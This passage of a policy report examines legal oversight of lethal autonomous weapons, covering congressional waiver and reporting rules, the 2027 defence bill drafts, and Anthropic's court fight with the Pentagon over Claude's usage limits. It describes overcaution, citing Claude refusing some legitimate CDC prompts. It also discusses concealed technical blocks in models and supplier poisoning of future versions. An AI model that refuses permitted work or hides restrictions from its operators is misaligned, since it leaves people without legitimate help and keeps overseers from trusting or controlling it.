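| 2025, section 1066 | Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 2029 | Weapons approved, refused, still under review or given a waiver |
| 2026, section 1061 | Any waiver under the directive or its successor | Within 30 days of the waiver | The reason, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last |

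The 2026 act also extended the yearly reports to cover legal reviews, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Pentagon should therefore have to disclose waivers of legal reviews as well as senior reviews.

The reports go to the armed services and appropriations committees of the House and Senate. Other members of Congress and the public do not automatically receive them. The first yearly report was due at the end of 2025, so these committees should already know whether any weapon has passed senior review, which the Pentagon no longer discloses publicly. If the Pentagon did finish rewriting the directive in September 2026, the committees should have been told by early October.

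A waiver notice must be unclassified, but the secretary of defense can add a classified annex. The unclassified part might then give the reason as "urgent operational need" and leave the details to the annex. Members of Congress can read an annex but cannot freely discuss it. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress, but their own chamber could still discipline them. The Supreme Court confirmed the constitutional protection after Senator Mike Gravel read from the secret Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting in 1971.

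A late report has no automatic consequence. The 2026 act does not make a waiver's validity depend on the notice, so the robot can stay at the fence while the committees write to ask for the report.

The notices also have gaps. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not tell the committees when it extends a waiver beyond the expected date, and that a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in later reports. They suggest requiring an update in both cases. Their amendment would not help with a weapon that officials have classed as semi-autonomous, because such a weapon needs no waiver. It also would not help if a new directive abolished senior review, because the committees would get one notice of the change and after that there would be no waivers to report.

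### The Senate committee's framework

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed regulating these weapons directly, for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would put the directive's review into law. Arms Control Today reports that the draft would also require a way for operators to end an attack, a fail-safe that lets them take manual control, and monitoring data and targeting records that would help an investigator.

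The draft would also set up an incident repository covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. At the depot, a near miss might be the supervisor stopping the robot just before it shot a mechanic. Without a repository, people outside the unit might never learn of the incident, and the commander of another depot could buy the same robot without knowing about it.

The draft forbids using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill.

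Most of the framework comes from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June. The committee changed and added to it, so the bill's wording is only a guide to the wording of the draft. But the bill shows how a legislature can make a review compulsory and weaken it at the same time.

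The directive lets any one of three senior officials block a weapon. The Coons–Reed bill gives the decision before fielding to the under secretary for research and engineering, who must consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs but does not need the vice chairman's agreement. The under secretary for policy, who alone blocked the depot robot in the earlier example, would have no vote, and the robot could be deployed at the fence. The review would also be less independent of weapons developers, because the under secretary for research and engineering oversees much of the Pentagon's technology development.

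The bill's main exemption is also wider than the directive's. It keeps the directive's references to supervision, equipment and the type of attack, but does not require the weapon to be defending a place or vehicle with people in it.

The bill also doesn't settle how much human judgment is enough. It divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels, but defines them by how dangerous the weapon would be if it failed. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to life, and level 2 covers the rest. The depot robot is plainly level 2, but its commander can't determine from that what the supervisor must know or do before the robot fires. The bill's ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment depends on the same phrase.

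In other respects the bill is stricter than the directive. An approval would last three years, after which the weapon would need another review. Weapons that the Pentagon exempted under the old process would also need one, unless a new exemption covered them. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure realistic testing, including tests for unexpected behaviour, however the Pentagon had bought the weapon. But the bill treats a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon as approved, and does not define how similar it must be. A contractor could describe a new target-recognition program as a variant of the old one.

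### Waivers and a committee's objection

The Coons–Reed bill has no general waiver for urgent military need. If Congress enacted it in that form, a deputy secretary would have difficulty using the directive to waive a review required by statute. But Basumallik and colleagues found that the Senate committee's draft does not directly address the directive's waiver, and they think it is unclear whether the waiver would still apply.

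The bill would let the under secretary for research and engineering waive the updated legal review that a weapon needs before fielding, either in response to a real-world conflict or for a "compelling national interest". The text allows a temporary waiver "for longer than one year". As written, this sets no maximum, so it may be a drafting mistake for "no longer than one year".

Another clause covers weapons that no person continuously monitors. The secretary could exempt such a weapon after a review found it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives. The secretary would then have to notify the defence committees, and the exemption would apply only if no committee objected within 30 days. Unlike existing notices, this one would let Congress act before soldiers use the weapon.

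A committee veto is also probably unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel an immigration decision. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. A single committee's objection meets neither requirement. Congress could solve this by prohibiting unmonitored weapons unless it passes a law approving one, though approval could then take months because the legislative calendar is crowded.

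In a similar review, Germany's government has long submitted arms contracts worth more than €25 million to the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before signing them. This lets legislators stop a purchase or attach conditions, but does not give them the same control over later software updates or where a commander sends the weapon. The governing parties also normally have a majority on the committee.

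### What the House wanted

The House draft takes a different approach. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, compared with 90 days in President Trump's June memorandum. Basumallik and colleagues report that the update would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating each use of force. This would help investigators more than another general statement that humans remain responsible. But an army could meet the requirement by writing a supervisor's name on a form without giving that person control.

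The House draft also covers software that recommends targets or plans attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Pentagon would have to write or revise guidelines for such systems, so the rules would apply to software like Maven as well as to weapons that fire by themselves.

A separate House bill would require by law "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because of the "or", a supervisor who only watches might satisfy the law. For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. This addresses the danger of two programs giving the same answer because they rely on the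 same outdated file, but it would not help if the independent source were also out of date. Missile defence would be exempt.

Senator Rounds worries that policies on autonomy go out of date within months. This is a stronger objection to a statute than to a directive, because a deputy secretary can correct a directive with a signature. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting detailed rules expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit them. But if Congress then failed to agree on replacements, the rules would lapse and the Pentagon would regain its old discretion.

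### The negotiated text of 8 December

On 14 July the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to move ahead with the committee's bill, but the motion failed because it needed 60 votes (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its June draft and the House bill. Neither chamber appears to have passed that text by 9 December, so none of it is law yet.

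The announcement doesn't list which provisions the negotiators kept, and provisions from earlier drafts can be dropped at this stage. For example, Zengerle (2026), in *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say*, reported that measures to integrate the two countries' militaries more closely were gone. Neither source establishes whether the Senate's weapons review survived or, if it did, whether it includes a waiver. The June framework is therefore evidence of what the committee wanted, but it doesn't establish that the Pentagon must follow it.

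The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), lists a section on the deputy directors of operational test and evaluation and the availability of annual reports, and another on standards for autonomous weapons that protect against small drones. These headings show what Congress is legislating about, but not how strict the provisions are. For example, negotiators can keep the title "human oversight" on a section while replacing its ban with a request for a briefing.

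For the depot robot, the important details are whether the Army may field it before the review is complete, who can waive the review, and on what grounds. A clause letting the secretary waive it for "national security" would leave the Pentagon almost as free as it is now. A waiver limited to 90 days, with a full review before any extension, would be much harder to abuse.

### How a president can resist

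A president who dislikes part of a defence bill can veto only the whole bill, which also delays pay rates, ships and construction. Congress can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each house, as it did in January 2021 after President Trump vetoed that year's defence bill. More often, presidents sign the bill and object to parts of it in a signing statement, a written comment published when the bill becomes law.

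A president can use a signing statement to tell officials how he or she intends to interpret a law, and to warn Congress that he or she may not follow some of it. The law stays in force. In 2005 Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of detainees. President George W. Bush signed the ban but wrote that the executive branch would apply it in a way consistent with the president's powers as commander in chief. A president could write almost the same sentence about a ban on fielding unreviewed robots.

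President Obama's exchange of five Taliban prisoners for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured American soldier, shows how such an objection can work. The 2014 defence act required 30 days' notice to Congress before any prisoner left Guantánamo Bay. Obama signed it but stated that the limits on transfers would in some circumstances violate the separation of powers. In May 2014 the administration made the exchange without giving the 30 days' notice. Officials argued that delay would have endangered Bergdahl's life and that Congress had not meant the rule to apply in such a case.

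The Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, concluded that the Pentagon had broken a similar notice rule in a spending law and spent money that Congress had not made available. The House passed a resolution condemning the exchange, but nobody was prosecuted and the prisoners did not return to Guantánamo. A president has less reason to defy the notice laws on autonomous weapons, because they allow the Pentagon to report after it has acted, but this also means Congress has less opportunity to prevent the action.

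Officials can also avoid a constitutional dispute by reading a statute narrowly. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires presidents to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. During the 2011 air campaign in Libya, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities, partly because American forces faced little danger. The Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025 about its strikes, many of them by drone, on suspected drug boats. Armed robots let officials make this argument more often, since one reason to use them is to keep soldiers out of danger.

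The Pentagon could try to avoid the waiver law's reporting requirement by reading "waiver" narrowly. Suppose the deputy secretary declares the depot robot's deployment an "operational experiment" and concludes that no review is due until the experiment ends. The Pentagon might then say that it has waived nothing and has nothing to report. That argument is weak if the robot carries live ammunition and guards a real fence, but the committees can dispute it only if somebody tells them about the robot.

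Secrecy makes all these methods easier. A president can cite the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Egan* to claim constitutional control over classified information, and then delay or limit what the committees receive. Under *Youngstown*, a president who defies a statute is in the weakest legal position, but that matters little if nobody who could object knows about it.

### Money, hearings and appointments

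Congress's strongest tool is its control of spending, because the Constitution forbids the executive to spend money without an appropriation. Congress can use a funding limit to forbid a weapon's use without creating a new review. For example, it could bar the Army from spending money to field robots that select people as targets until three named officials have approved the robots. An official who knowingly spent the money anyway could face criminal penalties under the Antideficiency Act, though no one is known to have been convicted under it.

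A legislature has successfully restricted a weapon before. In December 1985 Congress barred the Air Force from testing its new anti-satellite missile against an object in space as long as the Soviet Union refrained from similar tests. The Air Force had just launched two target satellites for the tests. It obeyed the ban and kept testing the missile without hitting anything in orbit, and the Reagan administration cancelled the programme in 1988. However, a test in space is easier to detect than a change to a robot's settings, which soldiers can make inside a locked building.

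Congress can also withhold money until it gets information. The 2026 defence act withheld a quarter of the defense secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon supplied, among other things, unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. The Senate committee's 2027 draft, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), uses the same method repeatedly. One section would limit the Air Force secretary's travel money until a briefing about a laboratory project takes place. Congress could attach a similar condition to an overdue waiver notice, which would give a senior official at least some reason to avoid delay.

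Committees can subpoena documents and call officials to testify. A hearing can establish who requested a waiver and what the test results showed, but it cannot cancel the waiver, and the most useful answers may come in a closed session. Congress can also lose interest. The 2027 draft would repeal dozens of older reporting requirements, many from defence acts less than ten years old. Some of those reports were probably a waste of time, but Congress could remove the yearly report on autonomous weapons just as easily.

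Senators could also refuse to confirm a deputy secretary, under secretary or vice chairman who will not promise to limit waivers, though the promise would not be legally enforceable. Holding up appointments may also fail to change a policy. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville blocked more than 400 military promotions for months to protest against the Pentagon's support for travel to obtain abortions. He eventually lifted most of the holds, and the policy remained.

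All these methods need a majority, or at least one determined senator, that wants a confrontation. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both 2027 drafts as attempts to check the Pentagon's policy power after disputes over the Iran war and the firing of military leaders. Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House when the committees wrote those drafts, so members can push back even when the president is from their own party. But their motive could fade as those disputes do, or when a new war makes delaying a weapon look irresponsible.

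### Why civilian AI laws leave armies out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed general law on AI, but it would not cover the robot at an army depot because it excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who sells or uses it, so it also applies to a private contractor guarding the depot for the army.

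The Act's preamble gives two main reasons. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, and the drafters considered international law a better framework for AI used in lethal force. Relying on international law is less reassuring because states have not agreed on rules for autonomous weapons, and each government conducts its own weapons reviews under that law.

The exclusion ends when the system takes on a civilian purpose. If a company adapted the depot robot's camera and recognition software to watch for trespassers at a chemical plant, the Act could apply. The obligations would depend on what the software does there. The makers might have to document risks that the Act did not require them to document when the software was used to aim a gun.

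The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty does not cover "matters relating to national defence", so it places no duties on a government that fields the depot robot. Governments also do not have to apply it to national security work, such as an intelligence agency's surveillance software, but the treaty records their understanding that such work must respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions.

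Despite both exclusions, European armies are still bound by the law of war, their national constitutions and, in many situations, human rights treaties, so an unlawful killing remains unlawful. A national parliament could pass a law on armed robots, because the EU Act leaves that power with the member states. But a legislature that wants an outside check on its army's robots has to write one specifically for the army, and will face the same arguments about secrecy, speed and command that Congress has faced.

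## Can the company that supplies the AI hold to its limits?

A company that supplies an army's AI software can limit its use in robots through a contract clause, without the majority a legislature would need, provided the army will sign it. Anthropic set such limits on its AI model, Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms came to allow work such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon told the company to drop both limits, and banned Claude when the company refused.

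### From a contract clause to a ban

Anthropic's limits caused little trouble at first. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when they discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Officials wanted a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance.

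Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits for different reasons. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued mainly that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms in all Pentagon AI contracts |
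| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces that the company is a supply chain risk |
| 3–4 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation, and Anthropic receives it |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |
| 26 March | The California court suspends the measures before it |
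| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He threatened that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the limits. That 1950 law lets the president require companies to fill defence orders. The threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the second that the department can't do without it.

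Hegseth's announcement on 27 February also barred every military contractor from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, including those unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this. The formal designation was narrower, but it was the first of its kind against an American company, according to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Mayer Brown.

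### Two powers to exclude a supplier

Hegseth relied on two statutes about security risks in the supply of information technology. Each defines a supply chain risk differently and has its own route to court, so Anthropic had to sue twice. Under the newer statute, an excluded company has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

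| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence act that followed a 2010 Senate report on cyberattacks | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same first two acts, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
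| Court | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, 2–1 |

The second and third rows account for much of the difference between the two results. Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term, which is hard to call subversion by an adversary, but a court can call it that by reading "manipulate" broadly enough.

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

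Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment prohibits. The company had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Once it did, the government had to prove that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

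The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term in private. Judge Lin did not believe them. The limits had been in place for two years, and nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute reached the newspapers. The official who wrote the memo behind the supply chain risk designation complained in it of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day the company received the formal notice, the same official emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

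Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the risk assessment while he was also negotiating the contract. Pentagon regulations require the assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence. Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell Congress which less drastic measures he considered, but Hegseth sent six committees identical letters that discussed none. The Coons–Reed bill would give Michael's office the final decision on fielding autonomous weapons, and his part in this review is a reason to want a second official to approve those decisions too.

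Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It can only train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before use. Government lawyers dropped Michael's claim and argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do that, and that the Pentagon had no specific reason to suspect Anthropic. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

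The ruling protects Anthropic's right to criticise the government and to compete for other work, but not its limits on how Claude is used. The California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes, so the secretary could have replaced Claude through ordinary purchasing rules and probably would have won in court.

### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

Bot Mutiny, a blog that covers AI disputes, gives the fullest account of the other decision in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that section 4713 requires no bad motive. They took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and might use that control to withhold a function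 the Pentagon wants. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

In response to the evidence that Anthropic cannot interfere with an installed model, they wrote that the Pentagon will need newer models because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a fair point, since AI models date quickly, but it does not explain why the Pentagon's own tests would miss a problem in the next version.

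The majority also disagreed with Lin about motive. It found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. This finding is more worrying for a supplier that wants to keep a limit, because the refusal alone is enough to exclude it, whereas under Lin's account it could protect itself by avoiding publicity.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She interpreted "manipulate" from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being officially labeled a threat to national security.

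Henderson's reading fits the purpose of the law better, because saboteurs hide what they do and Anthropic had put its limits in writing. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, although it had before it an older law that said "adversary". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the Pentagon could use the law to coerce suppliers. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, so its members have an interest in the outcome.

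At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The model's unpredictability, which the judges treated as a reason to distrust the supplier, is at least as good a reason to distrust a weapon that uses the model.

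Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Full appeals courts rarely agree to rehear cases, but Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably take this one. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* points to three major cases since 2018 in which that court reversed rulings for the executive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as open in mid-November, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

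### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It said the contract allowed all lawful purposes, but that its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit depends on rules that the government writes and can change, although it sounds like Anthropic's, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater", though OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the business.

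In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a fact sheet on the June memorandum, mentions the agreements but does not name the companies or give the terms. Hegseth's January order covered every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the eight companies presumably accepted "any lawful use" in some form. They may have negotiated exceptions that neither side has published.

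The memorandum, NSPM-11, makes it harder for any supplier to do what Anthropic did. It requires companies to get approval before they disable or modify a system that US forces depend on. It also reportedly directs agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly resist, with waivers of up to a year. A waiver would let a unit keep using a model while it looks for a replacement. The Pentagon needed to do the same with Claude, which it gave its offices 180 days to remove.

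The White House also wants agencies to buy advanced models from several vendors and blames the previous administration for their dependence on single suppliers. Using several vendors is sensible because a unit with two models can keep working if one fails. It also takes away most of a supplier's bargaining power, because the Pentagon can reject one company's limits and still have access to an advanced model.

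Suppose the depot robot uses a commercial AI model to recognise armed intruders, and the supplier discovers that the latest version mistakes a long wrench for a rifle. The supplier wants to withdraw that version at once, but the memorandum requires it to get approval first. While an official considers the request, the robot could mistake a mechanic carrying a wrench along the fence for an armed intruder. Without the rule, though, a supplier could withdraw a model during a raid because it disliked the war. An emergency procedure could deal with both dangers by letting the supplier warn the commander directly and leaving it to the commander to switch the robot off.

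### Who should decide what the model is fit for

The government's strongest objection is that nobody elected Anthropic. The argument for preferring national command to outside reviewers is even stronger against a firm that answers to investors. Hegseth called the company's terms an attempt to "seize veto power" over military operations. In his public refusal, Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He denied that declining to supply AI for two uses amounted to making a military decision.

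That denial is fair if the Pentagon can buy elsewhere, but less convincing once soldiers depend on the product. In a court declaration, Michael described a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin's order treats this as an offer of flexibility, but it would be useless to a commander with a missile on the way. Commanders need to know before an operation what the software will refuse to do. Thayer (2026), whose institute is close to the Trump administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California decision gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty.

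The company's best argument is that it knows its product. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from understanding how these models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". A developer that has watched a model fail in thousands of tests may well know more about those failures than an officer who has used it for a month. When a seller says its product is not good enough for a job, it usually gives up money, which makes the warning more believable. Michael suspected that Anthropic wanted the publicity, and a reputation for caution does have commercial value, but probably less than the business of the Pentagon and its contractors.

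This argument supports the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance. Anthropic also raised a technical worry about surveillance, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But whether surveillance law has fallen behind the technology is a question for Congress, and training a model gives a company no special authority to answer it.

Anthropic's knowledge is also incomplete, because it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or how the department uses Claude. The Pentagon tests each version on tasks like those it has in mind and may learn things about the model in military use that Anthropic never will, so each needs the other's information. A rule requiring suppliers to disclose known failures to the officials who test and approve weapons would give the army most of what the supplier knows without giving the supplier a veto. The officials could still ignore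 a warning, but they could not later claim they hadn't received it.

### What each kind of limit can withstand

A supplier that does not want its model to select people as targets can prevent this in three ways: by forbidding it in the contract, by building a technical block into the software, or by refusing to sell.

Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and the California court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems. If the Army had put Claude in the depot robot, Anthropic would have learned of it only from a leak, a news report or an honest customer, and could have sued for breach of contract only after the robot had started shooting. A contract term still offers some protection beforehand, since government lawyers read contracts and most officials prefer not to break them. But the buyer has to agree to the term, and the Pentagon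 now asks for the opposite one.

A technical block, such as training the model to refuse any request to choose a human target, works even when the supplier cannot see what the customer is doing. But the model may also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some legitimate prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A robot that wrongly refused to act during a raid could get the guards killed.

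Blocks are also vulnerable to government pressure. The Pentagon tests each model before installing it, and if the supplier discloses a block, officials may reject the model or demand a version without it. If they hold a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, their engineers may be able to train the refusal away. Concealing a block is close to the sabotage that both statutes were written to prevent. Under the appeals court's reading of "manipulate", even a supplier that openly trains its model to refuse certain requests could count as a supply chain risk.

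Refusing to sell has held up best so far. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, and no court has decided whether that law could force a company to train a model without its usual limits. But a refusal covers only the company's own future products. Anthropic cannot switch off the version the Pentagon already has, so that version keeps working. Another supplier can also sell the Army a model for the same robot, and that model might be worse at telling a mechanic from a raider. A company can therefore refuse to take part in something it considers unsafe, but its refusal does not stop the Army from using the robot at the fence.

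Refusing is also expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. In April the appeals court called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and declined to suspend the designation. Anthropic had enough other customers to keep refusing while it went to court, but a start-up that sells only to the military would probably have had to sign.

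## After a wrongful killing, does any inquiry or court hold someone to account?

Suppliers, reviewers and supervisors can all fail to stop a robot from killing the wrong person. Officials say that a human is responsible, but someone has to hold that human to account. The Patriot investigations of 2003 concerned a weapon that could choose its own targets, but most of the evidence about military inquiries comes from attacks that people ordered, where it should be easier to hold someone to account. Three of the best-known US attacks of that kind hit an Iranian airliner, a hospital in Afghanistan and a family's car in Kabul.

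| | Iran Air 655, 1988 | Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Kabul car, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 290 | At least 30 by the official count, 42 by the charity's | 10, including 7 children |
| Finding | Mistakes under pressure, but no culpable conduct | Human error and equipment failure; breaches of the law of war, but no war crime | Errors and confirmation bias; no breach of the law |
| Discipline | None | Administrative action against 16 people, no court martial | None |
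| Payments | $61.8 million in 1996 | $6,000 for each death, $3,000 for each injury | Promised in 2021, still unpaid in May 2023 |

### What the investigators found

The US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. The airliner had taken off from an airport that Iran's air force also used, and Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether it was attacking. Some of his crew reported that it was descending, although the ship's data showed it climbing, and the investigators never worked out why the crew made this mistake. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed their findings in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He accepted that the crew had made mistakes, but found nobody culpable and held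 Iran mainly responsible. The regional commander had censured one officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the censure withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

Crowe was hardly a detached reviewer. He had told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its usual corridor, but the investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. His review blamed the Iranians for starting the fight at sea. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that the *Vincennes* was inside Iranian waters when it opened fire on the gunboats, and that the admiral who gave permission did not know this.

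Crowe concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had "performed as designed". He found that its data were accurate but that it was not designed to tell one type of aircraft from another. Kahn and colleagues go further, crediting Aegis with identifying the airliner as civilian. Crowe also wanted better displays, including one that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He cleared both the crew and the system, but conceded that they had worked badly together.

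At Kunduz, the crew of an AC-130 gunship mistook a hospital for its target, a building held by insurgents about 400 metres away. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, had given US officials the hospital's correct position. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew could not readily consult the list in flight. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the crew began firing at about 2:08 a.m. MSF staff began warning US officials at 2:19. People with the power to stop the attack were on duty throughout, but the warning had to pass through several levels of command, and the ground commander did not stop the attack until 2:38.

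The US commander in Afghanistan, General John Campbell, concluded that some personnel involved in the airstrike on a Doctors Without Borders (MSF) hospital had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) explains that the military did not call this a war crime because none of them knew the building was a hospital. Investigators thought the commanders should have known, according to PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital*. The penalties ranged from retraining to removal from command, and a reprimand can end an officer's hopes of promotion. MSF called the penalties "out of proportion" to the destruction of a hospital, Lincoln Daily News reported. MSF had asked for an inquiry by a standing international fact-finding commission, but the commission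 needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan and did not get it.

US forces watched a white Toyota for eight hours before the Kabul strike. A bomber had killed 13 US service members at the airport three days earlier, and the strike team believed the car was carrying another bomb. Its driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes). He found no violation of law, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a two-page summary of a classified report. The team also failed to notice a child just before the strike, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors*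 (2021).

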